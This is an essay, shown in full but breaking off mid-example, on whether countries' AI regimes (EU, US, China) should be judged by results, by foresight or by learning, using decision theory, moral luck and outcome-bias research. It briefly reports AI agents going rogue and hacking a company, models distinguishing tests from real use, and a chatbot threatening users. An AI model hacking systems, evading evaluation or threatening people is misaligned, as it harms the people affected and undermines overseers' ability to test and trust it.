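# Should countries' AI policies be judged only in hindsight?

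## The question and the policies being compared

Governments are writing rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone can see how those rules turn out. Some want developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. Others let developers release it first and deal with any harm afterwards. In ten or twenty years, people will look back on these choices, and some countries will seem wise and others foolish. Whether hindsight is the right way to judge a policy is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge, and in decision theory, the study of rational choice. People could instead judge a policy in at least two other ways, by what its makers knew when they chose it or by how well it helped the country notice and correct its mistakes.

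An *AI regime* is all the laws, agreements and practices by which a country governs AI. (The EU counts as a country here because it makes AI law for all its members.) A *national alignment policy* is the part of the regime meant to keep advanced AI systems acting as people intend and under human control. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nudes, belongs to its AI regime but has little to do with alignment, because such an app does what its user wants. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a case that alignment policy does cover. After AI agents from the American company OpenAI went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, the European Commission asked OpenAI and its rival Anthropic how many such incidents they had had and what they had changed since.

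Regimes also differ in strictness. A *restrictive regime* requires people to prove their AI is safe, get permission or wait before they develop or release it. A *permissive regime* lets people develop and release AI first and responds to harm afterwards. Real countries combine elements of both.

### The three regimes in December 2026

In *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, Sun (2026) uses the legal scholar Anu Bradford's labels to describe the EU's regime as rights-oriented, the American one as market-driven and the Chinese one as state-led. These labels are a fair start, but each leaves out a lot.

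The EU leans restrictive. Its central law, the AI Act, sets out four levels of risk and nine banned practices, according to the European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*. The last of the bans applies from December 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict its access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These powers are broad on paper, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement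 began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk summarises an open letter objecting that the heaviest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. EU lawmakers have also postponed the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, because the technical standards that companies would need were running late.

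In the United States, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the spring of 2026, and according to Sun, the White House wanted to keep the states from filling the gap. An executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating how companies develop models, and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. The states have resisted, and California now requires large developers to take steps to reduce risk. "Permissive" describes federal law better than federal conduct. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a European think-tank report whose supporters include Amazon and Microsoft, finds that Washington has moved away from leaving AI to the market and now seeks influence over the whole industry, mainly to win a race with China. Uuk (2026) reports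 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Washington opposes international regulation because it says rules would slow innovation. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, so the federal position may shift again.

China has no single AI act. Its regulators take what Sun calls "small steps and targeted cuts", with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-made content. Providers file their algorithms with the state. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national law for the first time in January 2026, and a trial guideline from April requires expert review, organised by government departments, for high-risk work such as systems that can sway public opinion. CERRE places China at the far end of state control, with private firms in effect subordinate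 to the state's aims. One of those aims is to spread AI through the whole economy. China is hard to place on a single scale from loose to strict because it regulates particular uses strictly but promotes AI in general.

### When to regulate and when to evaluate

People arguing about AI policy often treat two questions of timing as one. The first is whether the state should regulate before or after a harm occurs. The second is whether people should evaluate a policy before or after they know its results.

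*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides regulation, as lawyers usually do, into *ex ante* measures, which aim to prevent harm, and *ex post* measures, which respond to it. Licences, tests before release and limits on what a model can do are preventive, while incident reports and orders to take down content are responses. Liability law does some of both, since it compensates victims after harm occurs and the threat of having to pay gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

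Whether a preventive or a responsive policy works better depends on the harm. Prevention is worth more where the damage can't be undone, as when a deepfake swings an election, or where harm spreads faster than regulators can act, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, their rules can easily be too broad. Responding lets a society learn from real harms and adjust, but people suffer those harms before the law changes.

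Prevention and response also differ in who pays first. Developers pay for prevention and usually pass the cost on to their customers. Under a system of response, victims bear the losses first and then seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive. Curl and Rozenshtein think this matters most for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and for large groups in which each person's loss is too small to sue over. They expect an effective regime to need both prevention and response.

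None of this settles when to evaluate. Each way of regulating can go with each way of judging:

| | Judged before the results | Judged after the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulation before harm** | Do present forecasts justify a licensing rule? | Did the licensing rule prevent accidents, and at what cost? |
| **Regulation after harm** | Does present evidence justify relying on lawsuits? | Did the lawsuits compensate victims and deter other companies? |

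A person can consistently believe that waiting for a disaster before regulating is reckless and that nobody can tell whether a regulation was good until its results are known. A good argument for regulating early is therefore not an argument for judging the regulation before then, and someone who wants to judge policies by their results doesn't have to favor delaying regulation.

### The evidence dilemma

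AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments therefore risk acting badly if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait for proof. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". The report is a review of the science by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

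The wording has shifted between editions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, quotes the first edition, from January 2025. In that edition, early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting might "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI abilities suddenly leapt ahead. In the 2026 edition, early measures may be ineffective "or even harmful", and the executive summary adds that acting too early can entrench them. Waiting leaves society "vulnerable". These small changes matter for comparing policies because an unnecessary rule wastes effort, whereas a harmful and entrenched one does damage and is hard to remove. The newer wording makes the dangers of acting early and of waiting look more nearly equal.

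Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to ignorance and secrecy. Developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and tests before release do not reliably show what it will do in use, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Developers also know things about their training data and internal tests that they do not share with governments. The speed of AI development makes both problems worse, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while a major law usually takes years. Some rules, for example, decide which models to cover by how much computing power was used to train them. That measure was reasonable when lawmakers chose it, but developers have since learned to make models more capable by using extra computing power when the models answer, which a threshold based on training does not count.

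Bommasani and colleagues argue that California should favour policies that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents, and should not treat observed harm as the only evidence. They point out that people can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. The reasoning is sound, but the example is an easy one because physicists understand how bombs work. The same report describes wide disagreement among experts who read the same evidence about AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control over AI systems. Some expect such harms to be decades away, while others thought in 2025 that they could come within months.

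The evidence dilemma is about when to regulate, but it also affects evaluation, because each side of it describes an error that may look obvious later and did not at the time. It also helps to explain why results are so scarce. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how new rules in the EU, South Korea and California would affect companies' practices or the risks themselves. A year later, the EU has had the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models for four months.

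### Three standards, and what a comparison is for

Under the *results standard*, people judge a policy only by how things turned out. Under the *foresight standard*, they judge it by the evidence and options available when the government chose it. Under the *learning standard*, they judge it by how well it gathers evidence, keeps options open and corrects errors.

Suppose a government blocks a new model because tests suggest it is dangerous, and two years later researchers establish that the model was harmless. The decision fails the results standard because it denied the country two years of use and prevented no harm. It may still have been correct by the foresight standard, if the tests were the best available and indicated a serious danger. A supporter of the learning standard would ask how the government found out it was wrong and how long it then took to lift the ban.

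People compare policies for different purposes, and which of these standards is best may depend on the purpose.

One purpose of judging a policy is to give credit or blame, as a parliamentary inquiry does after an accident and voters do at an election. These judgements are about a person or a government, and what they could have known seems to matter.

Another reason to judge a policy is to learn what to copy. Officials in a third country who are deciding whether to adopt something like the EU's AI Act want to know what the law does, and have little interest in whether European lawmakers deserve praise. A law that lawmakers arrived at by luck would suit these officials as well as a carefully reasoned one, provided that it caused the good results and would cause them again elsewhere. The second condition is hard to meet, because a rule that works well in one setting could fail in another.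 Sun argues that each regime fits its home: the EU's industry depends on small companies, American federalism splits authority between Washington and the states, and China's ministries make rules jointly.

The remaining purpose of judging policies is to choose one now. A government that has to decide in December 2026 whether to require tests before AI systems are released cannot yet know the results of its decision. It has to rely on forecasts, early experience from elsewhere and whatever its advisers can find out in time. To follow the sound advice to pick the policy that turns out best, it must first guess how each policy will turn out.

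### Two invented countries

A simple example helps distinguish the standards. Two countries, P and R, each choose an AI regime and keep it for ten years. P's regime is permissive and R's is restrictive. P benefits more from AI but runs a larger risk of disaster.

| | Country P (permissive) | Country R (restrictive) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the decade | 10 units | 4 units |
| Chance of a disaster | 10% | 2% |
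| Cost of the disaster | 100 units | 100 units |

Each country can suffer the disaster at most once. If it does, it keeps its gain but loses 100 units. The two disasters are independent, so whether one happens doesn't affect the chance of the other.

The numbers are invented and are not estimates for the EU, the United States or China. They are round to keep the arithmetic easy. The units combine everything a country cares about, which is a large simplification. CERRE finds that all three real regimes pursue much the same aims, including preventing harm, protecting rights, promoting innovation and guarding national security, but rank them differently. So officials in Brussels and Washington could look at the same decade and disagree about how many units it was worth.

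The example also simplifies by treating the two countries as independent, so that R's caution protects only R and P's disaster harms only P. In practice, companies often deploy in one country a system that they built in another, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the harm may fall far from where the developers built it. The example also assumes that both governments know their exact chances of disaster, which no real government does.

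## The case for judging by results

Suppose ten years pass in the two invented countries and neither suffers a disaster. P, the permissive one, ends up with 10 units and R, the restrictive one, with 4. Someone who holds the results standard would call P's policy better without asking what P's ministers knew or how carefully they thought. There are good arguments for this standard from ethics, the law of evidence, economics and politics, even though it looks harsh on unlucky governments and generous to reckless ones. Some of these arguments support much stronger claims than others.

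### What policies are for

The simplest argument is that people want to benefit from AI and be safe from it, and nobody wants a well-reasoned AI policy for its own sake. Forecasts, consultations and impact assessments are worth having because they make good results more likely. If a badly reasoned policy leaves everyone better off than a well-reasoned one would have, it is odd to say that the country should have chosen the well-reasoned one.

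The closest position in philosophy is *objectivism* about "ought". In *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, Spelman defines it as the view that a person's moral obligations do not depend on that person's beliefs or evidence. Subjectivists hold that they do. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that every trial supports, and the patient turns out to have an allergy that no test could have detected. A subjectivist would say the doctor did what she ought to have done, while an objectivist would say she ought to have prescribed something else, even though she could not have known that.

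Objectivism supports judging a policy by its results only with the further premise that consequences are the facts that matter. Spelman points out that philosophers have traditionally stated all three leading theories of ethics in objectivist form, and only one of them, consequentialism, judges actions by their consequences alone.

In *Results the Test of Right and Wrong*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore defends a principle with two parts. The first is that whether an action is right always depends on its total consequences. The second is that if it is right once to prefer one set of total consequences to another, it is right to do so in every choice between exactly similar sets. On this principle, the agent's state of mind doesn't affect whether the action is right. If two governments have the same options with the same consequences and make the same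 choice, then both are right or both are wrong, even if one commissioned three years of research and the other tossed a coin.

Moore knew that this sounds strange, and he answered by separating whether an action is right from whether the person deserves blame for it. If someone takes every care and their plan fails because of an event nobody could have foreseen, they have acted wrongly but do not deserve blame. A person can also deserve blame for an action that was right. So P's ministers may have been reckless and still have chosen the right policy.

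Objectivists often point to how people ask for advice. A minister who asks a scientist "Should we require tests before release?" already knows what the ministry's own evidence supports. If the scientist has just discovered something alarming and replies "Yes, you should", the minister will take this as the correct answer. A strict subjectivist seems forced to say that the answer was false when the scientist gave it, because the minister's evidence did not yet support tests.

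The obvious objection to judging by results is that no government can follow the instruction to do whatever will in fact be best. Peter Graham defended objectivism against a version of this objection in a 2010 article. He replied that conscientious people care more about avoiding grave wrongs than slight ones, so they will sometimes choose an option they believe is slightly wrong because the alternatives might be very wrong. He returned to the debate in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), with what he calls a tentative defence.

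In the example of the invented countries, the permissive regime avoids disaster nine times in ten, and whenever it does, it achieves more than the restrictive regime could have. A conscientious government might still choose the restrictive regime, accepting that this is probably a small mistake in order to avoid the risk of an enormous one. Objectivism is a way to judge the choice afterwards, so the government needs some other rule for making it.

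Under Moore's test, an action with good consequences is still wrong if another available action would have had better ones. P's 10 units alone therefore do not show that P chose rightly. We also need to know the *counterfactual*, meaning what P would have gained under a different policy. R's 4 units are at best a rough guide to that.

### Results as evidence about decisions

People who would rather judge governments by their reasoning also have grounds to look at results, because results can be evidence about the reasoning. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, explain when. They sort what people know about a decision by who knows it:

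- *Actor information* is what only the decision maker knew at the time.
- *Judge information* is what only the person evaluating the decision knows, which usually includes the outcome.
- *Joint information* is what both of them know.

In their view, information that arrives after a decision cannot make the decision any better or worse, but it can help a judge guess what the decision-maker knew at the time. If people know only that a decision ended in a space-shuttle accident, they can reasonably start by suspecting that someone decided badly.

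Suppose a government waives a safety test after a confidential briefing from a developer, and the model then causes a serious accident. The public has not seen the briefing. An accident is more likely if the briefing contained warnings than if it was full of solid reassurance, so the accident gives people some reason to suspect that ministers ignored warnings. They have more reason to rely on the outcome if ministers are likely to misdescribe what they were told, and Baron and Hershey think outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive. If the government publishes the whole briefing, the actor information becomes joint information and the accident has nothing more to add about what ministers knew. (Baron and Hershey's experiments found that people go on counting the outcome even then.)

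Outcomes can also teach people the odds. Someone who draws cards from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black learns a little about the mix from each draw. Drawing from an ordinary deck, and putting the card back each time, teaches nothing about the odds because the mix is already known. Advanced AI is more like the unknown deck, but this kind of learning needs a series of similar decisions, and no country has made many.

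Courts constantly judge decisions after the fact, and the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin thinks they are too quick to ignore outcomes. *Hindsight Evidence*, her essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, opens with *Sherrod v. Berry*. A police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. In 1988, the majority of a federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought his being unarmed could help the jury decide how he had moved and whether to believe the officer, since a man reaching for a gun may well move differently from one reaching for his wallet.

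According to Wittlin, an outcome is evidence of a bad decision to the extent that bad decisions produce it more often than good ones do. In her example, three-quarters of good decisions turn out well and three-quarters of bad ones turn out badly, so a bad outcome raises the chance that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%. She argues that jurors can reach much the same conclusion without the arithmetic by asking which side's story better explains what happened.

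A bad outcome counts against the people who made a risk estimate only if it suggests that the estimate was wrong and the error suggests that they were unreasonable. If a government calls the risk from AI negligible and a disaster follows, people have some reason to think that the estimate was too low, but it is harder to tell whether the government was unreasonable. If most independent experts had made the same estimate, the mistake is weak evidence that the government was incompetent.

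Some bad outcomes are also stronger evidence of fault than others. An investment adviser who promised safety and lost 2% of a client's money may have been unlucky, but one who lost 99% may be a fraud. A smaller harm can be more damning than a larger one. Leaving a sponge inside a patient reflects worse on a surgeon than losing a patient to a heart attack, because good surgeons sometimes do the second but hardly ever the first. By the same reasoning, an AI accident of a type that developers had already reported to the regulator would count against a government more heavily than a larger accident of a type nobody had described.

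Wittlin also sets limits on the use of outcomes, which matter a great deal for AI policy. Suppose a father looking after his children's money bets half of it on black at roulette. The chance of losing is 52.6%, so whether he wins has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent. Outcomes also can't show how to balance costs against benefits. If one treatment costs $1 million and has a 25% chance of saving a patient, and another costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance, a hospital can't use one patient's survival to decide which to offer.

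Much of the disagreement between permissive and restrictive regimes is about how to balance growth against risk. Two governments could agree exactly on the chance of a disaster but disagree about how much growth to give up to reduce it, and a single decade's results would not show which was right. Outcomes may also be a poor test of rules that serve some other purpose, such as protecting people's autonomy, as parts of the EU's rights-oriented regime may do.

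Outcomes matter less when better evidence exists, but being willing to consider them can lead people to disclose that evidence. A defendant facing a damning result has a reason to produce the records that explain it, and a government that has to answer for an accident has a similar reason to release its own.

### Incentives when effort is hidden

Besides working out how good a past decision was, voters want to influence what governments do next. The economist Bengt Holmström studied a simple form of this problem in a 1979 paper, *Moral Hazard and Observability*. An owner hires a manager and cannot see how hard the manager works, only the result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. A fixed salary would give the manager no financial reason to work hard, so the owner ties pay to results. The owner then has to pay somewhat more on average, because the manager now bears the risk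 of bad luck.

Holmström then asked what else the owner should put in the contract. His answer, which economists call the *informativeness principle*, is that pay should depend on any signal that adds to what the result already indicates about effort. Let *a* be the manager's effort, *x* the result and *y* some other signal. The signal adds nothing if the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together, given the effort, splits into two factors like this:

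f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x | a)

Only the last factor contains effort, and that factor does not contain the signal *y*. If the probability does not split in this way, the owner can write a better contract by using *y*. For example, a farm manager has no control over the rain, but a poor harvest suggests idleness more strongly in a year of good rain than in a drought. The manager's pay should therefore depend on the rainfall as well as on the harvest.

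Holmström's reason for counting results differs from Wittlin's. In his model, the owner can work out in advance how hard the manager will work under a given contract, so the owner learns nothing new about effort from a bad harvest. The owner cuts the manager's pay anyway, because the manager would not have worked so hard without the prospect of that cut.

Much like the owner, voters cannot see how carefully officials read a developer's safety reports, but officials who expect to lose office after a disaster have a reason to read them carefully. For this to work, voters have to punish bad results even when they suspect that the government did its best, so the apparent unfairness of judging by results is part of how it motivates people.

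Voters also have to see the results, and they may see only some of them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending pays for damage after a disaster, such as farmers' lost crops. Preparedness spending, on things like flood control, aims to reduce the damage beforehand. The paper estimated how each county's spending in the three years before an election affected the vote share of the president's party. The estimates accounted for the party's previous share, the amount of disaster damage, lasting differences between counties and anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

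Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These estimates are averages, so the next project might achieve less. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

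Delay does not seem to explain why voters failed to reward disaster preparedness, because they did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The form of the spending may explain part of it, since voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but did not detectably reward relief for whole communities. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters cannot observe how bad a disaster would have been without preparation.

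A defender of the results standard can reply that these voters applied it badly. Reduced flood damage is also a result, and voters who counted the damage avoided would have rewarded preparedness generously. That is correct in principle, but voters can't easily see avoided damage because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. AI policy has the same problem. When a test keeps a dangerous model off the market, people can see that a product is late but not the accident that would have happened. Until something goes badly wrong, voters who judge by visible results will probably favour permissive regimes more than the full results would justify.

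Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about disaster prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. The respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election, and they knew that any extra spending meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending gained a governor about 3.3 times as much support as raising relief spending. Voters have also approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that the researchers found, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

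The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it, as Gilens and colleagues suspect. If so, publicity could repair some of the damage to governments' incentives. But the people in the survey were told what each governor had spent and nothing about how any disaster turned out, so they were not judging by results. They rewarded prevention because it seemed sensible, which is much closer to the foresight standard.

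### Restrictions and the burden of proof

The political argument is that restrictions are coercive. Many political philosophers hold that when the state stops people from building or using a technology, it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Anyone can check harm that has already happened, but a specialist's forecast about systems that do not exist yet is much harder for outsiders to check, whether or not it is reliable. On this view, governments should leave AI alone until its results justify restricting it.

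Californian politicians made this argument in 2024 about SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a critique of this position, collects several of their statements. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California objected in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In 2025 he signed a narrower law of this kind.

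Mani Basharzad takes a harder line in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), a commentary for FEE, a free-market American organisation. It responds to "We Must Act Now", an open letter whose signatories include the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. Basharzad complains that the letter qualifies every prediction with "could", and argues that the predicted upheaval should already show in jobs and productivity figures. Basharzad wants governments to do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm, because early rules may stifle innovation and protect established firms from new competitors.

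Basharzad writes about jobs and the economy, where the case for waiting is fairly strong. Job losses show up in statistics, though sometimes late, and governments can help people who are out of work. The case is much weaker for a sudden or irreversible harm such as losing control of AI systems, which Basharzad doesn't discuss.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so researchers produce less evidence about them. A good record can mislead people too. The paper lists the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful missions among the reasons why warnings went unheeded before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence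 to delay regulation long after it was needed. The paper accepts that ignorance can be a reason to postpone bans and limits, but argues that it is a reason to introduce disclosure rules sooner.

The state also owes a justification to people whom a permissive regime exposes to risks they did not choose. Saying that nothing has gone wrong yet is a weak justification if nobody has looked very hard for problems.

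### "Results count" and "only results count"

A person could accept all of these arguments and still reject the results standard, which holds that *only* results count. Wittlin treats an outcome as a clue to the quality of a decision, useful mainly when people cannot examine the decision directly. Anyone who counts results for this reason already believes that the quality of the decision matters, so her argument does not show that only results count.

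The informativeness principle is even harder to reconcile with the stronger claim. In Holmström's model, the owner should use every signal that adds information about effort, so judging by results alone makes sense only when no other signal would add any. By the same reasoning, voters should also consider inspection reports and the minutes of meetings if these are available and help show how carefully officials worked.

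The evidence-first position is a version of the foresight standard. Lofgren, Newsom and Basharzad all judged proposals by the evidence available at the time and found it too thin to justify a restriction. They wanted strong evidence before governments acted, but they reached their verdicts without waiting for results. A strict supporter of the results standard would have had to say in 2024 that nobody could yet tell whether SB 1047 was a good bill.

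The remaining argument, from what policies are for, does support the stronger claim. If objectivism is true and only consequences matter, the full results determine which policy was right, whatever anyone knew when they chose it. Those results include what would have happened under the alternatives, so a country's actual record is never enough on its own. Officials in a third country might still want this verdict when deciding which law to copy. But it does not establish whom voters should blame, as Moore himself recognised, and it comes too late for a government that has to choose a policy now.

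## The case for judging by what was known at the time

Supporters of the foresight standard think an AI policy should be judged only on the evidence and options the government had when it chose the policy. In a 1984 passage that Baron and Hershey quote, the psychologist Ward Edwards argued that every real decision involves uncertainty and is therefore a bet, so whether it was a good one depends "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Baron and Hershey also quote a complaint from 1662 that people blame those who acted wisely for harm that happened by chance.

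A bet is usually rated by its *expected value*, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. In the example of two invented countries, permissive P's policy has an expected value of 10 − (10% × 100) = 0, and restrictive R's has an expected value of 4 − (2% × 100) = 2. By the foresight standard, R made the better bet, even though P will probably end the decade richer. The more cautious policy doesn't always rate higher by this standard. If P's chance of disaster were 7%, its policy would be worth 3 units and would be a better bet than R's, even if a disaster then happened in P.

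### Choosing an option that cannot be the best

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who ought to prescribe a drug that she knows is not the best one. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, discusses a numerical version by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would certainly cure him partially. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

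| Jill's choice | Possible results and their values | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 |
| Drug B | Certain partial cure (40) | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 |
| No drug | Certain permanent illness (0) | 0 |

Jill should prescribe drug B, even though she is certain that either A or C would do more good. By choosing B she gives up at most 10 units and avoids an even chance of killing her patient. Someone who looked only at the full results would say that she should have prescribed A, because A is in fact the cure.

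The miners case has the same structure. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| Rescuers' choice | If the miners are in shaft A | If the miners are in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
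| Block shaft A | All live | All drown |
| Block shaft B | All drown | All live |
| Block neither | One drowns | One drowns |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, an average of five will die if the rescuers block one shaft, and exactly one will die if they block neither. So the rescuers should block neither, even though they know that blocking the right shaft would save everybody. Kolodny and MacFarlane think this would follow from most reasonable moral theories, including those in which actions are not judged by their consequences.

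Suppose tests cannot show whether a new AI model is harmless or dangerous. Releasing it to everyone would be best if it is harmless, and banning it would be best if it is dangerous. A limited release to a few thousand closely monitored users is second best in both cases, because it gives up some benefit from a harmless model and allows some damage from a dangerous one. Once the truth is known, critics will always be able to name an option that would have done better. People who compare each policy with the best possible one will therefore fault every such compromise, even though compromise is often sensible when the danger is unknown.

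Kolodny and MacFarlane use the miners to set a puzzle that helps explain why hindsight is so tempting. "If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A" sounds true, and so does the same claim about shaft B. Since the miners are in one shaft or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the verdict that they should block neither. To avoid the contradiction, Kolodny and MacFarlane take the radical step of denying that people can always infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*".

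Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, offers a less drastic answer: the sentences about the shafts are true only as statements of what would be best, not of what the rescuers ought to do. If the rescuers guess, block shaft A and happen to save all ten, everyone should be glad, but the rescuers still took an irresponsible risk and deserve blame for it. Likewise, a critic who learns that a model was harmless can say that a full release would have been best, but needs a further argument to show that the government should have chosen it.

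Andrić admits that some cases seem to support the opposite view. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while acting on his best evidence about how to avoid both. When he learned the truth, he judged that he had acted wrongly, and many people would agree. Andrić leaves this conflict unresolved, so the miners case alone cannot show that the evidence always determines what a person ought to do.

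### How objectivists reply

Objectivists think that what people ought to do depends on the facts, not on their evidence. Their traditional reply, from G. E. Moore, is that people can be justified in saying something they do not know to be true if it is very probable, so a government can be justified in choosing whatever is probably best. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this does not help the rescuers, who know that blocking neither shaft is *not* the best option.

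Choosing whatever is most likely to be the best option in light of all the facts is also bad advice in general. A driver approaching a blind crossing on an empty country road can be nearly sure that no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably the best option by that standard. The driver should still slow down, because speeding would cause a crash in the rare case that a car is coming. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine. A choice under uncertainty depends on how much worse the worst option is, which a ranking from best to worst leaves out. P's policy has the same weakness as speeding through the crossing.

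A better reply is that "ought" has two senses. Jill objectively ought to prescribe drug A, but given what she knows, she subjectively ought to prescribe drug B. Zimmerman rejects this reply because Jill wants a single answer. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Since a conscientious doctor would prescribe B, he concludes that prescribing B cannot be wrong and that objectivism is false.

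Smith thinks this argument proves too much. If Jill were 99.998% sure that objectivism is true, and therefore that prescribing B is wrong, Zimmerman would still let her prescribe it. It is hard to see why 0.002% of doubt should make the difference between a conscientious act and a wrong one.

Smith invents a second doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry can do nothing or choose one of two treatments, and he knows the possible results but not their probabilities. The worst result of doing nothing has a value of −30. The treatments could leave the patient unable to use a hand, and their worst results have values of −110 and −160. A reliable senior colleague tells Harry that one of the treatments has the highest expected value, but not which one. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor might well do nothing. If so, Zimmerman's argument would also refute his own view that people ought to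 choose the option with the highest expected value. Smith concludes that the argument is faulty, not that doctors should always avoid the worst possible result.

Objectivism therefore remains tenable as a theory of which action was right. But objectivists need another standard for making choices, and it would be strange to ignore that standard when judging the people who made those choices. For example, most patients would not want a doctor who had gambled on drug A, even if the person treated had recovered.

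A real government's position is also closer to Harry's than to Jill's. It can usually list the ways an AI policy might go wrong, but there are no agreed odds for them. Judging it by foresight then means asking whether it dealt sensibly with its ignorance, since there may be no correct calculation to compare with its own.

### Moral luck

Philosophers speak of *moral luck* when people judge someone partly by things outside that person's control. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, imagines a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will have only a little carelessness to regret, although he was equally negligent. Nagel thinks the same is true in politics. If Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, Neville Chamberlain's agreement at Munich would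 still have betrayed the Czechs, but people would not remember it as a great moral disaster. Nagel accepts that people can assess such a choice by what its maker could have known, but thinks the results also matter because they determine what the person has done. He also finds it irrational to hold people responsible for luck, and thinks nobody has solved the problem satisfactorily. Bernard Williams, whose paper prompted Nagel's, argued that only success could justify a painter like Gauguin in leaving his family for his art. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* answers that the painter's justification depended on what he had reason to believe about his talent and his family's fate, even if he could later cite his success. That answer seems right for policies as well. Nagel's driver is a harder case because it is unclear how much to blame him, but he should have had his brakes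 checked whether or not a child appeared.

### Judging the odds after the event

People also tend to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened, which is called *hindsight bias*. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe the work, he gave people accounts of a situation and asked how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them what had happened but asked them to answer as if they didn't know. This group gave that outcome a higher probability than people who hadn't been told. Which details they considered relevant also depended on the outcome he had given them.

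In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether this affects judgements about precautions. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood. Hiring someone to watch the bridge and raise it would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. The precaution was therefore worth its cost if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10%.

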